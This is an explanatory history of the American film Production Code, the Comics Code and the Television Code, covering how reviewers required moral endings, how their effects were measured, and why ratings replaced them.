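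In June the association abolished the producers' jury and put Breen in charge of a new Production Code Administration. The association's member companies agreed not to release any film without a certificate from his office. They also accepted a fine of $25,000 for violations, but never had to pay it.

### From script to certificate

In August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about the script that became *His Girl Friday*, a comedy about newspaper reporters and a man condemned to death. Breen found most of it acceptable. He warned that British censors would reject any character who seemed insane, and that censors in places without capital punishment would probably cut a scene with a gallows, so the studio should film an alternative. He thought other censors were likely to delete talk of "doing away with the profit system". He himself objected to the word "lousy"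 and to any hint that a character was a prostitute. In a separate letter he said the story might offend journalists.

Five days later Breen met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to make the condemned man "a confused soul" and to remove the drunken reporters. Only some of these changes concerned morals, and few were due to the Code. The others were meant to anticipate the decisions of public censors or to avoid offending an influential profession. In his letters after 1934, Breen seldom distinguished between these reasons, so it's often hard to tell whether the Code caused a change in a film of the period.

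Breen's office had 72 hours to comment on a script. According to Maltby, these comments were officially only advice, and the office's only real power was to refuse the finished film a certificate. But Black writes that no film could go into production without Breen's approval. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because a studio was unlikely to pay to shoot a film that Breen had said he would reject.

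The studios and Breen's office bargained, and outright rejections were rare. Writers put in material they expected to lose, hoping to keep something else in exchange. When Breen told Warner Bros. that the story of *Each Dawn I Die* was "thoroughly and completely unacceptable", he was, in Maltby's reading, opening a negotiation. Warner's head of production, Hal Wallis, complained of "silly letters" from Breen's office and recommended inviting its staff to a meeting to talk them out of their demands.

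The office could influence the whole plot because it intervened at the script stage. Black illustrates this with *Gabriel Over the White House* (1933), in which an idle president has a car accident, becomes aware of the suffering of the unemployed and declares martial law. The producer ignored most of the trade association's objections to the script. Hays later obtained cuts and other changes, but they could not alter the film's basic character. Black concludes that this experience made Hays determined to control films before filming began.

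### Compensating moral values

At first, "compensating moral values" had a modest meaning. Thalberg proposed adding such values in borderline cases, and Joy took this to mean including scenes that upheld accepted standards. A studio could then tell a story about sin as long as the film included such scenes. *Safe in Hell* (1931) stayed just within the letter of the Code because its heroine finally sacrificed "her life rather than her virtue".

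Some Catholic critics thought this missed the point. In 1932 Gerard Donnelly, writing in the Jesuit weekly *America*, conceded that *Possessed* and *Back Street* contained no objectionable line or suggestive scene. He still called them among the most vicious films of the season, because they persuaded audiences to approve of immoral conduct. The problem, he wrote, was "not the theme, but the thesis". By this standard, a film could be unacceptable purely because of the lesson viewers might draw from it.

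The committee moved towards this view in 1933. That April its new director, James Wingate, wrote to the studio RKO about *Bed of Roses*, a Constance Bennett film that he thought glorified "an unscrupulous adventuress". He asked the studio to give the story "some positive qualities of retribution and regeneration" rather than milder scenes, so that the heroine would suffer for her conduct and become a better person.

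That summer, RKO adapted *Ann Vickers*, a best-selling novel by Sinclair Lewis that appeared to endorse its heroine's defiance of moral convention. The previous December, the producers' jury had passed *A Farewell to Arms* because of the quality of the book it was based on. Breen allowed no such exception for *Ann Vickers*. He called the script "vulgarly offensive" and demanded "a clear distinction between right and wrong". RKO changed the plot drastically and gave the production a lower priority. In Maltby's judgment, the finished film was less coherent and its theme contradicted itself. The story's point had been that its heroine's choices were hard to condemn, so any scene added to satisfy Breen would work against the rest of the film.

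Under Breen, compensation came to govern the whole plot. Maltby describes "a calculus of retribution or coincidence", in which either the guilty were punished or likable characters turned out to have been innocent.

Alfred Hitchcock's *Suspicion* (1941) took the second course. In the source novel, a charming husband commits adultery, steals, murders an acquaintance and finally poisons his wife. In the film, the wife suspects all this but is mistaken. Her husband is merely irresponsible and had been planning to kill himself. He repents, and they drive home together. The critic Katharine Coldiron, in *Cinema in a Little Mirror*, finds the ending rushed and unconvincing, and reports that Hitchcock later complained about it.

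Coldiron blames the Code, particularly its demand that films uphold marriage. She bases this on comparing the film with the novel and cites no correspondence from Breen's office. The studio may also have had its own reasons for not casting Cary Grant as a murderer. Whatever the cause, the change is the same as having Col steal to pay for his mother's operation. In both cases, the writer makes the crime less serious so that the character can have a happy ending without seeming to get away with anything.

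The Code protected institutions in a similar way. Black explains that Lord allowed a story to include one corrupt judge or policeman, as long as it did not present the whole system as corrupt. Ben Hecht, who wrote for Hollywood for more than two decades, summed up the results in his autobiography. A man who broke the law in a film had to die, go to jail, become a monk or return the money "before wandering off into the desert". Hecht was joking, but three of his four outcomes are punishments or penances that viewers could recognize without anyone on screen stating a moral.

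### Clear morals, uncertain events

Under Breen, filmmakers had to make clear whether a character had done wrong, but they could leave unclear exactly what the character had done. Maltby argues that plots became morally unambiguous while individual incidents became more ambiguous, especially when they involved sex.

The practice predated Breen's office. Joy had seen that studios needed to present subjects so that "the sophisticated mind" could draw conclusions while an inexperienced viewer noticed nothing. An adult could infer an affair, a child could miss it, and the producer could deny having put it there. The historian Ruth Vasey calls this "the principle of deniability". It helped studios sell the same film to the whole audience.

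In *Camille* (1936), Greta Garbo plays a Parisian courtesan. Viewers understand that she has sinned but would have trouble saying when or how. In *Dead End* (1937), a woman called Francie has a cough that could be a sign of tuberculosis, although anyone who knew the original play would suspect a venereal disease. *Bachelor Mother* (1939) used this kind of suggestion for comedy, with Ginger Rogers and David Niven playing characters who never notice how suggestive their situation is. A reviewer credited the director with the joke, but Maltby attributes it to Breen's office.

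Films could hint at a forbidden subject only as long as the studio could plausibly deny the hint. In 1935 Breen's office had a shot removed from *The Devil Is a Woman* because it showed rain falling on a door, an image that had come to signify prostitution.

The shorter ending for Pat and Col makes clear exactly what Pat does, but not what he feels or whether he is right. In *Camille*, the ambiguity is about what happens, not how to judge it. A film under the Code could therefore require a lot of interpretation and still leave its audience no choice about the moral.

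### Measuring the change

Letters and individual films can show how the Code worked, but not how much it changed films in general. Two economists, Jia and Strömberg (2025), set out to measure that in *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*. In a post of the same title, the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) explains that they used a language model to score films' compliance with the Code from IMDb plot summaries, and reproduces two of the economists' examples.

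| | *Baby Face* (1933) | *All About Eve* (1950) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance score | 2 | 8 |
| Treatment of wrongdoing | No moral punishment, cynical tone | Immoral behavior, but a moral resolution |
| Protagonist | Working-class woman | Middle-class woman |

Both films are about ambitious women who manipulate others. The second scored much higher because it condemns this behavior, so the score measures something close to compensating moral values. *Baby Face* scored 2 even though the studio had already cut parts of it to satisfy the trade association.

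Jia and Strömberg then used a regression-discontinuity design, which follows one trend up to a cutoff date and another after it, and looks for a jump where the two meet. If American films had been growing more moral at a steady pace, there would be no jump. A jump in July 1934, when strict enforcement began, is harder to explain by slow changes in taste. The researchers also scored foreign films as a comparison, because a worldwide change in filmmaking should have appeared in those too.

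They found that American films' compliance with the Code rose sharply after 1935 and stayed high for two decades. Some delay makes sense because many films released in late 1934 must have been written under the looser rules. Protagonists became less likely to be women or working class, and the films' political tone became more conservative.

Maltby's evidence on the political change points the same way. Breen saw nothing sinister in rejecting scripts with a villainous senator or dishonest police, and he suggested that the makers of *Winterset* replace the word "capitalist" with "lunatic". But much of this came from the industry's policy of avoiding controversy, which went beyond the text of the Code.

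No rule in the Code favored male or middle-class heroes. The change may have happened because many of the plots the Code discouraged had been about poor women who used sex to get ahead, as in *Baby Face*. In *Red-Headed Woman* (1932), Jean Harlow's character has a series of affairs and ends up living in luxury, unpunished. When studios stopped making such films, they would also have lost many leading roles for working-class women.

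Changes in genre may have added to this. Jia and Strömberg found that studios made films within each genre more compliant, but also made fewer dramas, which tended to comply less, and more westerns and action films, which complied more. As a hypothetical example, if half of all films are dramas that score 4 and half are westerns that score 7, the average is 5.5. If westerns grow to three-quarters, the average rises to 6.25, although no drama or western has become more moral. The studios that had turned from gangsters to sex in 1931 were already responding by changing their subjects.

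The response was stronger among companies with larger markets and among immigrant directors. These companies may have had more to lose from a boycott or a ban. Immigrant directors may have felt less secure in a country where critics often attacked the film industry as foreign and Jewish.

Other changes in American films at the time make it harder to isolate the Code's effect. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933, was an unexpected hit, and studios followed it with more adaptations of literary classics. An official of the trade association insisted that the studios had planned these films before the Legion's campaign, and Maltby agrees. Shirley Temple was the biggest box-office star from 1934 to 1938. Comparison with foreign films cannot rule out the influence of such purely American trends. But if the committee was already making films more moral before 1934, as Maltby argues,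 the jump would understate the Code's effect.

The scoring has weaknesses of its own. People wrote the IMDb summaries long after the films came out, and they may have known which films had a reputation for scandal. The language model's training data may have included those reputations too. Summaries also leave out much of the innuendo that Maltby describes, so the scores reflect what happens in a plot better than what an alert viewer could infer from a scene. The scores measure how moral films were on average, so they can't show whether films became more alike.

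The finding about protagonists is especially relevant to AI-written fiction because it suggests that pressure for moral plots can change who stories are about, even if nobody intends it to. A researcher who examined only the endings of AI-written stories could miss such an effect.

### Great films under the Code

Many of the best-loved American films were made under the Code, among them *Citizen Kane*, *Singin' in the Rain* and *Vertigo*. First Things' *The Golden Age of Censorship* argues that the Code kept goodness in film-makers' minds and that its limits encouraged them to be artfully indirect. In *To Catch a Thief* (1955), for example, Hitchcock cut from a kiss to fireworks. The article also quotes the producer Darryl Zanuck, who challenged anyone to name ten best-selling novels or plays that Breen's office had kept off the screen. History Today's *Sex, Violence, and the Hays Code* goes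 further, arguing that the Code often "encouraged greatness".

The critic Kayleigh Donaldson (2023) dismisses the examples too quickly when she calls the idea that films need censorship to be creative "laughable and utterly ahistorical", but the examples don't show that the Code made the films good. Hollywood was releasing more than 500 films a year for an enormous audience, and some would probably have been excellent under almost any rules. People also remember the masterpieces and forget the rest. The producer David Selznick, who worked under the Code, called Hollywood's output a "flood of claptrap".

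The dates don't fit especially well either. First Things cites the director Peter Bogdanovich, who dated the golden age of sound films from 1929 to 1962. By his dates, the golden age began before the Code existed and five years before strict enforcement started, and it ended six years before ratings replaced the Code.

Scripts on which the effect of Breen's office is known are better evidence, and those effects were mixed. The office gave *Bachelor Mother* a good joke but made *Ann Vickers* incoherent. Maltby reports that most critics prefer *His Girl Friday* to *The Front Page*, the 1931 film of the same play, but the story changed from a political satire into a romantic comedy between the two films.

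The defenders' most persuasive examples are of films suggesting what they could not show, as *To Catch a Thief* did with fireworks. Limits on what can appear on screen can reward ingenuity, but a required outcome gives a writer less to work with. George Cukor, who directed *The Philadelphia Story*, remembered the rule for adulterers as being that they had to be struck by lightning or fall down a well.

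## What did the comics and television codes do to stories?

Hollywood studios could bargain with Joseph Breen's office over how a plot should make up for wrongdoing. The code that American comic-book publishers adopted in 1954 gave publishers much less room to bargain. Comic books were thin color pamphlets that cost ten cents. By 1954 publishers were selling about 1.2 billion a year, mostly to children, according to the Library of Congress (2022). Estimates of the share devoted to crime and horror range from a fifth to a quarter.

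### From the hearings to the seal

In April and June 1954, a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York on crime and horror comics. Its best-known witness was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who blamed comics for violence among children, relying largely on cases from his own clinic. William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, told the senators that a cover with a severed head and a bloody ax was in good taste for a horror comic. The comics historian Amy Kiste Nyberg writes that the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page.

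The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) rejected government censorship and gave publishers the main responsibility for what they printed. The report came out five months after publishers had adopted the Code, though History Matters credits its warning about "other ways and means" with prompting the Code. In the summer of 1954, publishers faced more immediate trouble from bad publicity, local campaigns and wholesalers who were refusing to carry some comics.

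Gaines called the other publishers together to pay for research and a publicity campaign. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (Mitchell, 1982) recounts that the nine who came voted first to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, and that Gaines walked out. In September the publishers formed a new trade association, which adopted the Comics Code in October. By December, 28 of 31 publishers had joined. EC, Dell and the publisher of *Classics Illustrated* had not. Dell sold more comics than any other publisher and had never published horror.

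Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, ran the review office with five staff. They read the original artwork before printing, asked for changes and later compared the published comic with a microfilm of the pages they had approved. A comic that passed could carry a seal on its cover. By late December they had reviewed 400 issues and rejected 126 stories. They also had 5,656 panels replaced, about 14 an issue.

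The seal worked because most wholesalers stopped handling comics without it, except those from Dell and *Classics Illustrated*. The Senate subcommittee had thought it impractical for the country's 1,350 wholesale businesses to act as censors, since they received comics in cartons of thousands. The seal let them screen comics by the cover, without reading them. Gaines gave in and joined at the end of 1954.

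Two earlier failures suggest how much this mattered. In 1948 twelve publishers adopted a shorter code with its own seal, but they produced only a third of all comics, and by 1950 their association had given up reviewing. Members kept printing the seal, which appeared on the first dozen issues of EC's *Tales from the Crypt*, according to Paul Gravett's *Seal Of Approval*, a review of Nyberg's book on the Code. In Canada, Parliament banned crime comics in 1949. A Canadian legislator told the senators that they almost vanished within a year or so and were replaced by magazines about love and sex, but that crime comics gradually returned as the public became less vigilant. Most of the publishers were in the United States, where Canadian prosecutors could not reach them.

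### Rules for endings and attitudes

Many of the Code's 41 provisions dealt with pictures and words. They banned vampires, werewolves, gory scenes and revealing clothes, limited the size of the word "crime" on a cover and encouraged good grammar.

Other provisions dictated how a story ended. The broadest required that "in every instance good shall triumph over evil" and that the criminal be punished. Others covered what readers should feel. A comic could not present crime in a way that would "create sympathy for the criminal" or "promote distrust of the forces of law and justice", or show police, judges, officials or respected institutions so as to "create disrespect for established authority". Romance stories had to emphasize the value of the home and the sanctity of marriage.

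The Comics Code allowed stories about evil only "where the intent is to illustrate a moral issue". Read literally, this required the moral to be the reason for telling the story, whereas Hollywood could add a moral to compensate for a story about sin.

Neither ending for Pat and Col would have passed the codes. Both leave a theft unpunished, the long one because Pat forgives the thief. Having Col steal to pay for his mother's operation would create sympathy for a criminal. About the only safe ending is for Col to get caught.

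It is harder to show how often reviewers changed an ending. Mitchell reports that the most frequent change was redrawing women to give them what Murphy called "the Dior look". Since a comic usually contained three to five stories, the 126 rejections came to between 6% and 11% of the stories reviewed. But a writer who knew the rules would put the punishment in from the start, and that story would not appear among the rejections.

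### What disappeared

Publishers dropped horror first. Murphy had made its removal a condition of taking the job, and publishers canceled 35 titles before the Code took effect. Gaines dropped his crime and horror comics, which he said cost $250,000 a year. *Newsstand Period 1922–1955*, by the amateur historian Jamie Coville (2008), says publishers replaced some of the canceled titles with humor, romance and westerns, and the surviving horror became milder and closer to science fiction. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Comic Book Censorship 1948-1955* quotes the historian Bradford Wright, who found that comics now "championed without criticism American institutions, authority figures, and middle-class mores". If he is right, publishers had adopted the attitudes the Code prescribed as well as removing the gore.

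Wright's verdict is a historian's impression of many comics. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a citizens' committee in Cincinnati that rated comics every year. According to Mitchell, the committee found nothing objectionable in 41% of the comics it rated in 1954, 37% in 1955 and 57% in 1956. The rise in 1956 fits the view that the Code made comics tamer, but the share would also have risen if the worst titles had closed and the rest had stayed the same.

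In 1956 the committee objected to something in 105 of the 203 comics that carried the seal, but in only 10 of the 65 without it. Many of the comics without the seal probably came from Dell and *Classics Illustrated*, whose publishers had stayed out of the code because they thought their comics needed no policing. Wertham had already said that a mother was safer buying a comic without the seal.

Comics sales fell by about half. The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* estimated that publishers sold up to 90 million comics a month in 1953, 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million by the end of that year. *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent* (Moore, 2023) cites similar figures from the media historian Shawna Kidman, who found that the number of publishers had halved by 1956. Counts of the number of titles differ more. Mitchell reports a drop from 364 to 293 in less than two years, while Kidman reports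 a drop from about 600 to about 200.

Nyberg argues that the Code helped to close several companies, but that television was also taking readers away and distribution was in trouble. Coville writes that American News, which distributed about 300 comic titles, shrank from a national business to a regional one under pressure from a federal antitrust case. The publishers it had served had to find new distributors, which could take only the most popular titles.

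Television by itself doesn't explain the timing well. Americans bought millions of sets between 1948 and 1953, and comics sales kept growing for much of that time. The comics market was also overcrowded. The Senate committee estimated that the number of titles more than doubled between 1950 and 1953, and that a typical publisher had to sell about 65% of a print run to break even. Many titles may have been close to failing before Murphy's office opened.

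The campaign against comics would have hurt publishers even without a code. In a November 1954 Gallup poll, 70% of people partly blamed comic books for teenage crime, and by July 1955 about a dozen states had restricted or banned the sale of crime, horror or sex comics. The Code's effect is therefore clearer in what the surviving publishers printed than in how many publishers survived.

### "Judgment Day"

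The best-known quarrel over a single story was about "Judgment Day", a comic with no crime or horror in it that EC first published in 1953. An astronaut from Earth named Tarlton visits a planet of robots to decide whether it may join a galactic empire. The robots are identical except for their color, but the orange ones run things and the blue ones have worse schooling and living conditions. Tarlton turns the planet down but tells the orange robots to have hope, because Earth was once like this and changed. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and readers see that he is Black.

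In 1955 EC wanted to reprint the story in *Incredible Science Fiction*. According to Popverse, it was meant to replace another story that Murphy's office had blocked. The office objected to this one too. Al Feldstein, who wrote it, recalled that when Murphy told him the astronaut couldn't be Black, he replied that the astronaut being Black was the whole point.

Nyberg found at least three versions of what happened. Gaines said in an interview that the office rejected the picture of a Black astronaut with sweat on his face under the rule against ridiculing any religion or race, and that Murphy backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In another version, which the Library of Congress follows, Gaines never got approval and printed the story with the seal anyway. EC's business manager said the story was rejected because it had thinking robots in it, and Murphy believed on religious grounds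 that only humans could think.

The accounts agree that Murphy's office objected to an EC story, and the astronaut was still Black in the version Gaines printed. The reasons for the objection are less certain, because they come from people at EC who were angry with Murphy. Gaines resigned from the association in October 1955 and closed his comic-book line. He kept *Mad*, which the Code didn't cover because he published it as a magazine.

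"Judgment Day" openly teaches a moral. Tarlton explains what is wrong with the planet, and its rulers lose what they wanted. The story meets the Code's requirement that a story about evil illustrate a moral issue, and good more or less triumphs. If Feldstein remembered correctly, the problem was the particular moral it taught, at a time when racial segregation was still law in much of the American South. A story with a clear lesson could still violate the Code's demand for respect towards established authority, or offend a reviewer's sense of decency. The Code allowed for such objections with a clause banning anything indecent that went against its "spirit and intent", even if no rule mentioned it.

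### Television's milder version

The National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, now the National Association of Broadcasters, put its own code into effect in March 1952. *The Television Code* (1952) had much the same aims for drama. Writers had to make criminality "undesirable and unsympathetic" and treat police officers with respect. They could not present suicide as an acceptable solution to a character's problems or revenge as a justification for murder.

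The television code's section on children was more relaxed than anything in the Comics Code. It described crime, violence and sex as part of the world, and said that seeing some of this could help a child understand the world. Such scenes needed "indications of the resultant retribution and punishment", but these could be brief, such as a siren in the program's last minute.

Enforcement of the television code was weak. History Matters' *The Shadow of Incipient Censorship* reproduces a 1955 Senate report that describes a board of five unpaid members who met at least four times a year to consider complaints. The harshest penalty was the loss of a station's seal, which required a two-thirds vote of the association's television directors, and a station could keep broadcasting without one. By October 1954 the board had filed no charges. The association's president attributed this to stations responding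 immediately to the board's suggestions, though the board may also have suggested little.

| | Production Code | Comics Code | Television Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing | Punishment, remorse or a voice for good must balance it | Good always wins and the criminal is punished | Crime is unsympathetic, with signs of punishment |
| Who checks, and when | Breen's office, from script to finished film | Murphy's office, before printing | A part-time board, mostly after complaints |
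| Penalty | No certificate for release | Most wholesalers refuse the comic | Loss of a seal |

The Television Code counts sponsors and their advertising agencies among those with "a hand in the production of programs", and says they owe viewers good programs as well as advertisements. A sponsor could ask for a different ending to a drama before the broadcast, while the board usually heard about a program only after someone had complained. The sponsor's wishes may therefore have mattered more to a writer than the Code did.

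### Adults who read comics

Nyberg notes that reviewers gave the seal only to comics they thought suitable for the youngest readers. Yet many readers were adults. Moore cites Kidman's estimate that 70 million Americans read comics before the crash, when the country had nearly 60 million people under 20. Even if all of them read comics, about ten million readers must have been older.

Gaines had aimed some of his stories at adults, with plots about racial discrimination and mob violence. Film studios had catered to adults with hints that children would miss. Comics publishers had less reason to write for adults, since critics, senators and the new association all treated comics as children's reading. Nyberg argues that the Code reinforced this belief, although comics can be written for adults too.

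Wertham had asked for a narrower measure, a law against selling or displaying crime comics to children under 15, and he dismissed the Code as a publicity stunt. His law would still have let adults buy horror comics, but few wholesalers would deliver them to newsstands under the Code.

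## Why were the codes abandoned, and what replaced them?

Wertham had wanted a law on who could buy crime comics, rather than rules for their plots. Ratings, which are close to his idea, eventually replaced the codes. Film studios switched to ratings in 1968. Broadcasters dropped their code in 1983, but American television had no rating system until 1997. The last comic-book publishers kept their code until 2011.

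### A comedy without a seal

The large film companies could enforce the Production Code partly because they owned many of the theaters. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against them in an antitrust case, and over the following years they had to sell their theater chains. If Maltby is right that they had accepted moral rules partly to avoid antitrust action, they now had less reason to keep them.

The director Otto Preminger tested the Code in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about a young actress called Patty who talks freely about sex but means to wait until marriage. According to TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*, Joseph Breen found words such as "virgin" and "seduce" merely vulgar and objected more to the film's tone, though many people remember the quarrel as being about the words. The hero mocks Patty as a "professional virgin", and Breen wanted some condemnation of an older man who tries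 to seduce her.

Breen refused the film a seal, and Preminger lost his appeal. United Artists then left the trade association and released the film anyway, which no major company had done before. Some theater chains canceled their bookings, while others hoped to profit from the controversy. The trade paper Harrison's Reports (1954) counted almost 3,500 theaters in the United States and Canada that had shown it. TCM puts the film's American earnings at $4 million and ranks it 15th among the year's films. An advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953) claimed more than $8.5 million, but that was the box office total, and TCM's figure may be only the distributor's share.

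In the film, Patty keeps her resolve and the hero proposes, so the plot was hardly immoral. When censors in Birmingham, Alabama, tried to cut it and keep out anyone under 21, members of local women's clubs objected that it taught teenagers "a good moral lesson". The club members and Breen seem to have disagreed more about whether the story had to show disapproval along the way than about how it should end. In 1961 the film received a seal without difficulty.

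### What the Supreme Court changed

Public censors were losing power at the same time. In November 1950 New York State licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film, and a theater showed it for about eight weeks as part of a trilogy. State officials received hundreds of messages for and against the film, then withdrew its license because they considered it "sacrilegious".

In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech covers films, even though companies make them for profit. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that films might be especially harmful to the young, but held that this would not justify almost unlimited censorship. It wrote that a censor looking for sacrilege would have no guide but "the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies".

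The decision struck down bans on sacrilegious films but left open whether a state could censor obscene ones under a clearly written law. A concurring opinion in *Superior Films, Inc. v. Department of Education* (1954) argued that any advance censorship of films was unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court as a whole did not go that far.

The Production Code was a private agreement, so neither case applied to it, but it became less useful to the studios as public censors lost in court. For example, courts overturned bans on *The Moon Is Blue* in Maryland and Kansas.

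### From revisions to ratings

Television gave the studios a financial reason to change. Respress (1973) writes in *The New Motion Picture Rating Code and Its Effects on Teenage Audiences* that the number of television sets quadrupled in the 1950s while theater admissions fell by half. Families could watch wholesome entertainment at home, so wholesome films were unlikely to bring them back to theaters. Studios could instead offer adults material they could not see on television.

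By 1954 the producer Samuel Goldwyn was asking the trade association to revise the Code. Preminger increased the pressure with *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955), a film about heroin addiction, a subject the Code banned. It also succeeded without a seal. In 1956 the association dropped the absolute ban on stories about addiction but kept the Code's general moral principles.

The association then began making exceptions to its rules. History Today cites *The Pawnbroker* (1964), which broke the rules on sex, and *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* (1966), which broke the rules on language. The association approved both because they were serious films with a large potential audience. Warner Bros. released *Virginia Woolf* on the condition that theaters admit nobody under 18 without a parent. This was already a kind of rating, since it restricted the audience instead of changing the story.

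Later in 1966 the association replaced the detailed Code with a short list of standards and a label, "Suggested for Mature Audiences". The short list still opposed justifying wrongdoing. Two years later the association gave up the Code and introduced four ratings: G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for restricted and X for adults only. Because films no longer had to suit everyone, a film unsuitable for children didn't need a moral to make up for it.

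### Spider-Man and the comic shops

In October 1970 an official at the National Institute of Mental Health asked Stan Lee, Marvel's editor-in-chief, to include facts about drug abuse in the company's comics. Lee planned a three-issue story for *Amazing Spider-Man*. In the first issue, a boy on an unnamed drug thinks he can fly. He later stops breathing, and a policeman revives him. Spider-Man reflects that he would rather face "a hundred super-villains" than get hooked on drugs.

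The Code's reviewers rejected the anti-drug story in *Amazing Spider-Man*, even though it plainly illustrated a moral. None of the Code's rules mentioned drugs. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Amazing Spider-Man Anti-Drug Story Hastened Demise of Comics Code* (2017) explains that the reviewers relied on the Code's catch-all clause against indecency.

The fan history *Amazing Spider-Man #96 (May, 1971)* (2021) traces the dispute through the trade association's minutes. In January 1971 Carmine Infantino of DC proposed allowing stories about drugs, poverty, abortion and political unrest if they treated these in an "instructive positive fashion". Marvel supported him, but the representatives of Archie, Harvey and Charlton voted the proposal down. Even the more liberal side's proposal would have required stories on these subjects to teach a lesson.

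Marvel published all three issues without the seal. The association's president, John Goldwater of Archie, told the *New York Times* that "everyone is entitled to one slip", and Marvel promised not to do it again. Soon afterwards the association allowed stories about addiction, but only if they presented it "as a vicious habit". The clause, which The Hooded Utilitarian reproduces, also forbade emphasizing the "temporary attractive effects" of drugs.

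Marvel's defiance probably mattered less than its fame suggests. The minutes show that publishers were already inviting revisions to the Code in June 1970, four months before Lee received the letter, although Nyberg writes that Marvel's request to publish the Spider-Man story triggered a review. In December the publishers agreed to relax the rules on crime, sex and horror. The story seems to have hastened only the new rule on drugs, and the Code survived for another 40 years.

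A new way of selling comics did more to weaken the Comics Code. From the 1970s, specialist distributors supplied comic shops directly and, unlike newsstand wholesalers, did not require the Code's seal. The number of these shops grew from about 200 in 1977 to 500 in 1987, according to figures Deverell cites in *This isn’t a mudhole… It’s an operating table*.

In 1984, DC stopped submitting the horror series *Swamp Thing* to the reviewers after they rejected an issue. One of DC's editors told readers that orders from comic shops had risen by 50% in six months. DC also sold *Watchmen*, which began in 1986, through these shops. The 1954 rules would have forbidden its ending, in which a former hero fakes an alien attack and kills huge numbers of New Yorkers to prevent a nuclear war, and most of the other heroes decide to keep his secret.

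Publishers still used the seal for newsstand comics, and some creators had learned to argue with the reviewers. A 1987 cover of Marvel's *Power Pack* showed child heroes carrying a boy who, in the story, dies of a crack overdose. The writer, Louise Simonson, recalled that the Code did not allow dead children on covers, so she and the artists maintained that the boy was only unconscious. Marvel got the cover approved. Hollywood studios had used the same kind of deniability under Breen.

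DC considered the 1971 rules an embarrassment and threatened to drop the seal, which led to a looser code in 1989. In the new code, the Comics Magazine Association of America (1989) allowed much more but still wrote that "heroes should be role models". It also required every story about drug abuse to show the abuser suffering a physical, mental or social penalty. These rules applied only to comics that carried the seal, and publishers could sell comics without it through the shops.

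Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001 and set up its own ratings. By 2011 only DC and Archie still printed the code's seal. DC announced that January that it would stop, and Archie soon followed. The association then dissolved and gave the rights to its seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which defends comics against censorship, according to the fund's *The Comics Code*.

### How advertising rules ended the television code

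Broadcasters gave up their code after a dispute over commercials. MacCarthy (1995) explains in *Broadcast Self-Regulation* that they had already become wary of enforcing joint rules. In 1975, under pressure from the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), they added a rule that early-evening entertainment should suit the whole family. Television writers and producers sued, and in 1976 a federal judge ruled that the chairman had pressured the industry into a policy it did not want. The judge also strongly criticized broadcasters for letting a central body control their programs. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1979, but only because it thought the FCC should consider the matter first.

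In June 1979 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the code's limits on the amount and format of advertising a station could show. The department argued that these limits restricted the supply of advertising time and competition over formats. The U.S. Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) states that the case did not affect the rest of the code, so the rules against making crime attractive, for example, could have stayed.

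The broadcasters settled in November 1982 and soon abandoned the whole code. Broadcasting officials were already telling reporters then that all the restrictions might be dropped, according to NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*. MacCarthy attributes the decline of code-writing in the 1980s to hostile court cases, a less interventionist FCC and broadcasters' growing belief that they had full free speech rights. In 1990 the association issued new principles that repeated much of the old code's advice on violence, but it let each station interpret them.

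### Why the codes ended at different times

History Today argues that Hollywood followed public taste and dropped the Code when sex and violence became more profitable than restraint. Changing attitudes help explain why *The Moon Is Blue* could get a seal in 1961 but not in 1953. But they don't explain why the film code ended in 1968 and the comics code in 2011, since both operated in the same country and were meant to protect the same children.

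Free speech law doesn't explain the difference either. In the case about *The Miracle*, the justices quoted a 1948 decision in which the Court had held that freedom of the press covers entertaining magazines. Comic-book publishers still adopted their code in 1954 and kept it for 57 years. Antitrust law had a more direct effect because it limited companies' ability to act together. It separated the film studios from their theaters and made broadcasters wary of any joint code.

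The film and comics codes lost control over sales once a work without a seal could reach a large audience, and this best explains when they weakened. Competition and changing tastes then gave companies a reason to risk releasing such works. Loss of control explains television less well, since broadcasters abandoned their code under legal pressure, not because producers had found a way around it.

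If control over theaters was decisive, films should have become less moral before the Code formally ended. Jia and Strömberg found that compliance stayed high for about two decades after 1935, which suggests it began to fall in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the ratings system. But the studios were also losing families to television in those years, so we can't separate the two causes by timing.

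### Labels and their critics

Jack Valenti, who introduced the film ratings, called them "the sanest approach free men can devise" to inform parents. Early evidence on whether they worked was discouraging. Respress sent questionnaires to 900 high-school students in 30 states and to 106 theater owners. He concluded that the ratings were effective for about a quarter of teenagers, that about 30% of parents used them to choose films for their teenagers, and that teenagers easily got into restricted films. Richard Randall's earlier study of New York had also found that theaters enforced the age limits weakly, although many teenagers obeyed them voluntarily.

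Later critics worried more about the ratings' influence on film-makers. For the documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), Kirby Dick hired a private investigator to identify the raters, because the board kept most of their names secret. He also set scenes from differently rated films side by side to argue that the board was harsher on sex than on violence. These comparisons show apparent inconsistencies but not how common they are. A board that tries to reflect parents' concerns might also treat sex more strictly because parents do. Deverell adds that major studios have more power to negotiate a better rating, and considers the system a form of censorship in practice.

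Producers do change films to get a milder rating. For the American release of *Eyes Wide Shut* (1999), Warner Bros. hid parts of an orgy behind digital figures to get an R. This changed what viewers could see in one scene but not how the film ended, whereas Breen's office could require a new ending.

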